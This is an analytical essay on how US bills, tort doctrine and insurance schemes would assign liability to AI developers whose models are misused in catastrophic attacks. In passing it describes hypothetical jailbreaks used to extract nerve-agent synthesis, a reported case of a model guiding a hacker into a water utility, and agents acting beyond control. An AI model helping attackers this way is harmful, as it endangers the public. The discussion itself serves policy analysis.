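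The publishing condition is easy to meet. A protocol need only give a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests and precautions, and the bill sets no minimum for what those precautions must achieve. The developer must follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this would let a company that had promised to review flagged accounts stop the day after launch and keep its protection, unless a court considered that reckless. Under another clause, compliance with a similar framework in another state also counts, so a developer that already complied with California's SB 53 might have gained the protection without extra work.

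The threshold also means that a careless developer could owe less when more people die. If a court would award $5 million for each death, a developer whose model contributed to 99 deaths and no other injuries could owe $495 million, but it would owe nothing if one more person died.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed SB 3444. The company argued that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261 instead, which would have required public safety and child protection plans, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed a child. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar for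 developers very low, and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible".

There is a reasonable case for giving developers some protection, since fear of liability might lead them to withhold useful models. Trading protection for openness could also leave the public better informed. But Illinois would have given up its citizens' claims in exchange for documents they could mostly read anyway, because California already requires developers to publish much the same material without offering immunity, and New York will from January.

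The bill did not get past committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January unless both chambers revive it. OpenAI later switched its support to SB 315, the transparency bill that has since become law.

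### The federal shield, and what the administration says

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine conditional protection from liability for developers with a duty to disclose how they trained and specified their models. The protection would cover errors that AI tools make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them to serve clients. If a doctor relied on a model that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer. Developers would lose the protection if they had acted recklessly. The RISE Act would not affect the families' claims, because a poisoner is not a professional serving a client.

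The Trump administration has publicly supported liability rather than waivers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That principle is hard to reconcile with a liability shield like SB 3444's. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" for incidents involving their models.

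However, the administration does not want Congress to write new liability rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But the fertiliser makers won without a trial under existing law.

### Bills that treat a model as a product

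The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against the developer of any AI system, with no minimum number of deaths. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for distributing a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

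The word "misused" in the bill covers jailbreaking, because developers plainly foresee it. Victims would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of their harm. For claims of careless design, they would also have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to strict liability claims, and it does not define "unreasonably dangerous", so judges would probably apply the tests they already use for other products.

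Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court for damages, court orders and legal costs, and the US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties. Complying with a safety statute would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't settle the case. A product that violated one would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. If courts treated SB 53 as such a statute, families might prove a defect by showing that the developer had ignored its own published framework. The developer would reply that SB 53 regulates companies rather than products.

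The bill, S. 2937, would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier attack, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A guest post on the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet established liability. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but legislators don't have to wait for a verdict before making a rule.

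Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft of the Trump America AI Act, with very similar liability rules, on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years and fine developers of advanced AI at least $1 million a day for refusing federal evaluations. That repeal would probably matter more to social media companies than to AI developers.

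The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, addresses misuse more extensively than either Senate proposal. It would direct courts to consider whether a model's safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking" and the removal of its safety training. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, but not if it should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. That exception would cover the removal of refusals from most open-weight models. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

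The Future of Life Institute (2026) clearly means the bill to cover misuse by attackers. In a summary of the bill, it complains that developers face little accountability for the choices that determine whether a model "helps a terrorist build a bioweapon". The bill's text is less clear on this point. A model counts as a frontier model only if it could cause death or other serious harm while operating without meaningful human control. A developer might argue that a model which only answers questions can't hurt anyone until a person acts on the answers, and so falls outside the definition. The bill also declares that a model's outputs are part of the product, but a state law can't override the First Amendment, and courts would soon face the dispute over ideas and design that *Garcia* left unresolved.

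### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare developing and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, a label courts have also applied to blasting. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, which include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or together. A state attorney general could seek court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or uncapped penalties when the harm involved infrastructure.

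The bill adds up all the deaths that a developer's models cause over twelve months, whether or not they happen in one attack. A company with a billion users would therefore reach the threshold at one death for every ten million users. Strict liability might then apply to a series of unrelated suicides and shootings as well as to a massacre.

ARCH does not say whether a user's crime relieves the developer of liability. SB 3444 would have shielded developers from harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", whereas ARCH imposes liability only for harm "caused by" a model. A developer would argue that the poisoner caused the deaths and the model merely helped. The families could cite the Alaskan explosives case and ARCH's stated purpose of giving victims a remedy without proof of negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". The families seem to have the better argument, but adding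 the words "or materially enabled" would have been an easy way to avoid the dispute.

For open-weight models, ARCH limits liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of release, including those caused by altered copies. The bill exempts businesses that only build on someone else's model, so the software company in the poisoning case would owe nothing under it, although families could still sue the company for negligence.

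### 120 deaths under three bills

Suppose the poisoner spends weeks getting past the model's safeguards, then uses the model to make a nerve agent and kills 120 people. He could not have found the crucial step elsewhere. The developer had published a safety plan and a report on its tests, and it had followed the plan up to the launch. At $5 million per death, the damages come to $600 million.

SB 3444 would apply to this attack because it involved a chemical weapon and more than 100 deaths, and the model materially enabled it. Under the bill, the developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless. The families' lawyers would search the company's records for evidence that its testers had used the same jailbreak and that executives had launched the model anyway. The families would lose if the records showed only that the safety team had underestimated the danger.

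Under the AI LEAD Act, the published plan would count as evidence but would not protect the developer from liability. The families would have to show, for instance, that the developer could have run a better filter at reasonable cost and that this filter would probably have stopped this man. If they succeeded, the parties would still dispute how much the developer owed. The bill holds a user who intentionally misuses a model liable in the same way as a developer. When both contribute to the harm, it makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct".

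That wording combines two rules that normally conflict. Joint and several liability usually lets victims collect the whole sum from any defendant who can pay, while liability for a portion limits each defendant to its own share. If a jury blamed the poisoner for 95% of the harm and the developer for 5%, the developer would owe $600 million under joint and several liability but only 0.05 × $600 million = $30 million if it were liable for just its portion. In the second case, the families would not recover the remaining $570 million, because the poisoner has no money. For deliberate misuse, this clause could matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

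Under the ARCH Act, the developer would owe the full $600 million if the court accepted that the model had caused the deaths, regardless of the plan or how good its safeguards were. The developer could recover part of that from other developers that had contributed to the model.

If the man had instead told an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers and 120 patients had died, SB 3444 would not have protected the developer. The other two bills would apply much as before.

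### Bills about agents that hack

Congress has recently paid more attention to AI agents that attack computers without being told to. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that hacking laws can be hard to apply to such incidents because prosecutors must prove intent, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports.

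Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. As the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) describes it in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. People who recklessly deployed an agent would face criminal and civil liability for the damage. A developer would face the same liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison.

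This bill covers deliberate misuse, but only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that explained how to make a nerve agent. 葉 describes testimony about a model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and made more than 2,800 attempts to break in with login credentials. Prosecutors can already charge that attacker, and the bill would let them also charge the developer if it had built the AI agent without reasonable safeguards.

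Its civil provisions would reverse a rule in the current hacking law, which lets victims sue but expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. The criminal provisions are more unusual, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and American law seldom imprisons people for ordinary carelessness, though the Clean Water Act allows it for some pollution. A prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable, and experts currently disagree about what counts as reasonable.

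Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. Hawley is out of step with much of his party. According to Roll Call, most Republicans on the subcommittee talked about staying ahead of China.

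Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the bill would make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. But Trahan presents the bill as a remedy for harms that developers' agents cause, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That description fits an agent that broke into a hospital's network better than a chatbot that answered a poisoner's questions.

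Three members of the House, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, have drafted a much broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at agents that escape control, not at people who misuse them. The families could say that the developer never intended its model to help a murderer, but the model only answered its user, and the user took the action against third parties.

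| Proposal | When the developer is liable or protected | Who may sue, and for what | Does it reach deliberate misuse? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 3444** | Protected from claims over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, if it published safety documents and was not reckless | Blocks suits | Yes, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Stalled since May |
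| **RISE Act** | Protected when professionals use its tools for clients, unless reckless | Blocks clients' suits against developers | No | Introduced 2025 |
| **AI LEAD Act** | Liable for negligence, broken promises or a defective product | Victims and attorneys general; damages, court orders, penalties | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Introduced 2025 |
| **Blackburn draft** | Much as in AI LEAD | Victims; damages | Probably, as in AI LEAD | Draft, March 2026 |
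| **Model product liability bill** | Liable for a defective frontier model | Victims; whatever state product liability law allows | Yes, including jailbreaks | Template for states |
| **ARCH Act** | Strictly liable from 100 deaths, 500 injuries, over $1 billion of damage or major disruption | Victims and state attorneys general; damages, court orders, penalties | Probably | Template for states |
| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known its agent could hack | Attorneys general; criminal and civil penalties | Yes, for hacking only | Announced September 2026 |
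| **CLAIM Act** | Liable for harm by its agents, even with reasonable care | Victims; damages | Doubtful | Draft, October 2026 |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Liable for its models' unintended actions | Injured third parties; separate civil penalties for breaking safety rules | Probably not | Draft |

### Blocking a model instead of suing later

The SAFE AI Act relies mainly on prevention. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That power covers misuse, since a model may be dangerous because of what an attacker would learn from it. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

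Two other bills in Congress would also let the government block models, and would use independent organisations to test them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so families could still bring tort claims, which rest mostly on state law. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

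The revised bill differs sharply from the first draft, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June. That draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

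Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department's view. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and keep state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

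That restriction applies to orders to suspend a model, so the families in the poisoning case could apparently still sue for damages. But they couldn't get a state judge to order the model taken offline while it was still helping other attackers. They would also lose the frameworks published under SB 53 as evidence, though the federal disclosures might replace them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the override language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

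Federal approval can also block tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because Congress had included a clause in the law on medical devices that overrode state requirements that differed from the federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug, because Congress had passed no such clause for drugs. If the MONITOR Act became law, developers would cite their federal approval in court, but whether it protected them would depend largely on what Congress wrote about state law.

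The administration has tried to limit state regulation without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that threatens states with the loss of federal funds. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, describes a bill to undo the order. The order can't abolish negligence claims, because a president has no power to repeal state tort law. It is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's faith in liability, which depends mainly on that law. A state might put its federal funds at risk by adopting the ARCH Act, which singles out AI developers, but probably not if its judges only applied ordinary negligence law to a developer.

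## Can liability deter a company that could never pay for the damage?

Liability alone deters such a company only weakly. A court can award $1 trillion against a developer worth $50 billion, but the developer can lose only $50 billion. Strict liability, as in the ARCH Act, would make the victims' case easier to win but wouldn't change that limit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how the limit affects a company's precautions. Let P be the yearly chance of an attack, L the loss and A the company's assets. A company that expects to pay for the whole loss weighs P × L when it chooses its precautions. If A is smaller than L, it weighs only P × A.

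### A $50 billion company and a $1 trillion attack

Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that someone uses a developer's model to start a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. Real pandemics can cost more. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate of $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States alone. Better safeguards would cost $300 million a year and halve the chance of an attack.

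- Saving to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Saving to the $50 billion developer under strict liability: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The developer skips safeguards that are worth more than three times their cost, because they would pay for themselves only if the developer had at least $300 billion to lose. A company worth $3 trillion would save the full $1 billion, so it would buy them. But even that company's market value overstates what victims could collect, because its shares would collapse once investigators traced the pandemic to its model. The company might also keep the model in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

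Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. The developer expects to pay 0.002 × A without the safeguards and nothing with them, so it buys them once 0.002 × A exceeds their $300 million cost. This lowers the asset threshold from $300 billion to $150 billion, but the developer with $50 billion still would not buy them.

Negligence does worse on the decision to release the model at all. Say the model earns $500 million a year after the cost of the safeguards, while the remaining 0.1% chance of a pandemic costs society an expected $1 billion a year. Nobody should release it unless the public gains a good deal from it beyond what the company earns. The $3 trillion company would hold it back under strict liability but would probably release it under negligence. The $50 billion developer would release it under either rule.

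A 0.1% reduction in the risk of losing the whole company is worth only $50 million to its shareholders. A reader commenting on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* thought the prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company like Facebook well enough, but the $50 million figure already accounts for bankruptcy. Managers who dread ruin might spend more than that to reduce the risk, while founders who are already betting the company on beating a rival might spend less.

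The risk of bankruptcy does, however, give a company a small incentive to spend on safeguards, which are in a sense cheaper because creditors could otherwise seize the money after an attack. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this incentive matters little when the harm is very unlikely, and that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem.

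### Shavell's four tests

A legislature could require the safeguards directly. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than the government does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. In the case of catastrophic misuse, a developer knows its model and sees how people try to jailbreak it, but the government knows more about weapons and who is trying to build them, and it keeps much of that secret.

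Companies' limited ability to pay clearly favors regulation over liability, since a rule can bind a company whatever its assets. The chance that a company will escape suit also favors regulation, since investigators may never learn which model helped the attacker. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes the standard remedy for escaped suits, which is to multiply the damages. A company that is sued for only one in four of the harms it causes should pay four times the harm when it is sued. But multiplying the damages doesn't help when the company couldn't pay even the original amount.

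Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone is harmed, while regulators must be paid every year. Lawsuits are still expensive, and Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. But neither cost should decide the choice between liability and regulation when the loss could be $1 trillion.

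By these tests, catastrophic misuse seems to call for regulation, but not regulation alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and companies expect to pay too little for the harm they cause. Under regulation alone, a developer that obeys every rule pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it still has too much incentive to release the model.

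*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability a much larger role. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so regulators cannot write adequate rules, but a developer that expects to pay for harm will look for new precautions. This is a good argument as long as the developer does expect to pay. Weil accepts that existing law does not create that expectation for the largest harms, and he proposes a remedy.

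### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to collect the money earlier. Conduct that risks an unpayable catastrophe will often cause smaller harms as well. When it does, the victims would receive punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's award:

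S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is this victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halved the risk of the injury would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would have cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

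Suppose a man uses the $50 billion developer's model to make a toxin and kills twenty colleagues, and a court values the deaths at $5 million each, or $100 million in total. The model also helps fraudsters steal $100 million. E_P is 1 for the poisoning because better screening for weapons work would have reduced the risk of the poisoning and of a pandemic equally. It is 0 for the fraud because better fraud detection would not have reduced the risk of a pandemic. The average across the two harms is 0.5.

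- N = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- Punitive damages per death = $2 billion × (5 / 200) × (1 / 0.5) = $100 million
- Total for twenty deaths = $2 billion

The swindlers' victims get no punitive damages. The developer pays $2 billion, which it can afford, for risking a pandemic that did not happen.

These figures assume that a case like the poisoning was almost certain to happen. If the chance was only 10%, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to deter it as much. The formula makes this adjustment, because a lower expected C_T raises the award. But if the chance was below 4%, the award would exceed $50 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if companies expect such warning shots to be rare.

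American law also restricts punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that rule, but it would be harder to avoid the limits that constitutional due process places on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be valid. The poisoning award is twenty times the compensation, so that guideline would cut it from $2 billion to $900 million. In Weil's own example, an AI system tricks patients into a dangerous drug trial, and each patient receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, which is 200 times as much.

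In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how far that reasoning could help Weil. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost all the victims of the imagined pandemic would be outside the lawsuit. A statute could instead impose a civil penalty payable to the state, which would avoid that rule, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply. Weil thinks legislation is more likely than a change by the courts.

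Small cases of misuse may also be poor evidence about large ones. A system that deceives patients has a fault that might recur with more at stake. A model that tells a gunman when a campus is busy has weak safeguards, but that doesn't show whether it could help someone make a virus. Fraud and harassment are far more common, but they are even weaker evidence. The best evidence of catastrophic risk would be the arrest of a plotter with a half-finished pathogen, but nobody could sue because nobody would have been injured. A state could fill that gap by seeking penalties without an injured victim, as SB 1047 would have allowed when a violation posed an imminent threat.

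Companies might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing cases without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil addresses this with E_P, which gives more weight to harms that share a cause with the catastrophe. This works only if a jury can estimate both E_P and N. The jury would have to judge N by what the developer knew or should have known at release, perhaps from tests of what the model could do, and for misuse it would also have to guess how many people would try. If it set N at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the $2 billion would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least has a real failure to examine. That is true, but a regulator can correct its estimate the next year.

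### Making developers insure

Insurance could pay damages that the developer can't, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the $50 billion developer insured itself for the full $1 trillion, 95% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance.

If an insurer sold $1 trillion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $2 billion a year without the safeguards and $1 billion with them. The developer would then spend $300 million on safeguards to save $1 billion. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards are in place. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has none of its own money at risk. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance could then make companies less careful than they would be without it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

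An insurer would therefore have to act rather like a regulator. It could hire people to jailbreak the model, charge more if they succeeded, and cover the developer only if it fixed the flaws they found. Weil suggests basing premiums on the computing power used to train the model, its safety test results and how the developer makes it available. If the developer decided to publish the model's weights, the insurer would have to assess the risk again.

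Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only where companies were already taking too little care, and only if the insurers' efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Frontier AI developers meet the first condition because they are racing for market share and each pays for safety research that its rivals can copy. Many are also young companies with optimistic founders. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because a company's customers have less reason to demand protection against those. He favors an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer, and would bar developers from meeting it through captives, which are insurers they own.

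Deliberate attacks complicate the use of insurance. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police", since attackers cannot insure their own crimes, but a developer could still insure itself against liability for carelessly helping an attacker. Trout also expects AI insurers to have less trouble with adaptive adversaries than cyber insurers have had. That seems too hopeful for misuse, because people who jailbreak models adapt constantly. A safeguard that earned a developer a lower premium in January might be useless by March.

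A more basic difficulty is that the loss could exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover, a large amount for one company. Together they would then have $70 billion at stake, and the safeguards would save them 0.001 × $70 billion = $70 million a year, still far below the $300 million cost. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, but he argues that better security and monitoring reduce large and small losses alike. He would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones.

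### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Meanwhile, start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch compete to provide dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors, as Weil notes.

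Most of this protects businesses that use AI from fairly ordinary losses. It would do little for the families of people killed with a nerve agent. Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. Older policies that don't mention AI may cover some catastrophic losses by accident, but their insurers have not charged for that risk and would probably exclude it after the first big claim. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham (2025) are more confident that the market will provide coverage, as it did for earlier kinds of liability. They may well be right about bodily injuries on an ordinary scale.

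Investors could supply some of the missing capital. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return unless a specified disaster happens. If it does, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the damage. The price of the bonds would also show how dangerous outside investors thought a developer was, though they would face the same lack of data as everyone else.

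### An insurer owned by the AI companies

In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) that the AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that Kvist and Dattani co-founded and that would gain if developers had to carry insurance. Trout did his earlier research before he joined, without the company's money.

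Members of a mutual have a reason to inspect one another, because one member's carelessness costs the others money, and they understand the technology better than any outside insurer. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. That protects it against one reckless member better than against members who all want lenient standards. His fallback is a scheme in which the government more or less forces ordinary insurers to provide cover jointly.

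*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which the developer responsible for the damage would pay until its money ran out, and its rivals would cover the rest. The law would apply to malicious use as well as accidents. Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as American banks pay for deposit insurance according to their risk (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

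If five developers worth $50 billion each shared liability, victims of a $1 trillion pandemic could collect up to $250 billion instead of $50 billion. The developer responsible would still lose only its own $50 billion, so it would have no more reason to be careful. Any extra deterrence would have to come from its rivals, who would need some way to monitor its business and make it change its behavior. A mutual insurer could give them these powers through its insurance contracts. Neither arrangement would easily bind a foreign developer that published an open-weight model and had no assets in the United States.

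### The nuclear model

The United States has used a shared liability scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A nuclear operator must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's commercial reactors contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. The scheme covers sabotage but not acts of war.

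After a serious accident, liability is strict in the sense that operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care. It is also exclusive in effect, because the operator's cover pays for the damage even if a supplier was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was responsible. Many other countries go further and make the operator alone legally liable.

Exclusive liability for the developer would simplify the poisoning case, because the families would have only one company to sue. But the software company that built the research assistant would then have less reason to keep the developer's filters switched on. The developer could restore some of that incentive through conditions in its contracts, if it could check that its customers obeyed them.

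Price-Anderson's liability cap is harder to defend as a deterrent. It protects a company that could have paid more, and the operator that caused the accident contributes the same amount per reactor as every other operator. Nuclear safety therefore depends heavily on inspection and licensing. Weil supports the shared contributions but rejects the overall approach for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model, and because he wants developers to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. Trout is more impressed by the insurers' role, noting that in the 1970s they estimated the frequency of serious nuclear incidents far better than the government did.

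Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge each of them a fee based on its risk. This comes closest to solving the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays for the expected loss before anything happens. The $50 billion developer could never pay $1 trillion, but it could pay $2 billion a year, and it would save $1 billion of that by adding the safeguards. The fee is hard to set, however. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and try to encourage honesty by rewarding answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. A developer with $1 billion a year at stake would still have a strong reason to argue that its model was harmless.

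### Insurance and immunity for terrorist attacks

The United States already has special rules for terrorism insurance. Trout puts insurers' losses from the attacks of September 2001 at $32.5 billion. Insurers then withdrew or restricted terrorism cover, which stalled construction projects whose lenders required it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer the cover to businesses and has the government share the largest losses.

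An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $5 billion of premiums and $11 billion of losses would bear the first $1 billion and a fifth of the other $10 billion, or $3 billion in total. The scheme caps total payments at $100 billion a year, a tenth of the loss from the imagined pandemic.

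The Act keeps insurance available but does little to prevent attacks. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's share, so the Act gives developers no reason to improve their safeguards. It also fits catastrophic misuse poorly. Insurers need not cover chemical or biological damage from an attack if their policies also exclude such damage from other causes. The Treasury must also certify that the attacker meant to coerce the public or influence the government, so a mass poisoning over a private grievance might not qualify.

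The SAFETY Act, also passed in 2002, protects companies that sell products for preventing terrorism or limiting its damage. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, victims of a terrorist attack cannot recover more from the seller than the amount of insurance the department required it to carry, and they cannot get punitive damages. If the product receives a higher level of approval, courts presume that the seller owes nothing, unless it deceived the department when it applied.

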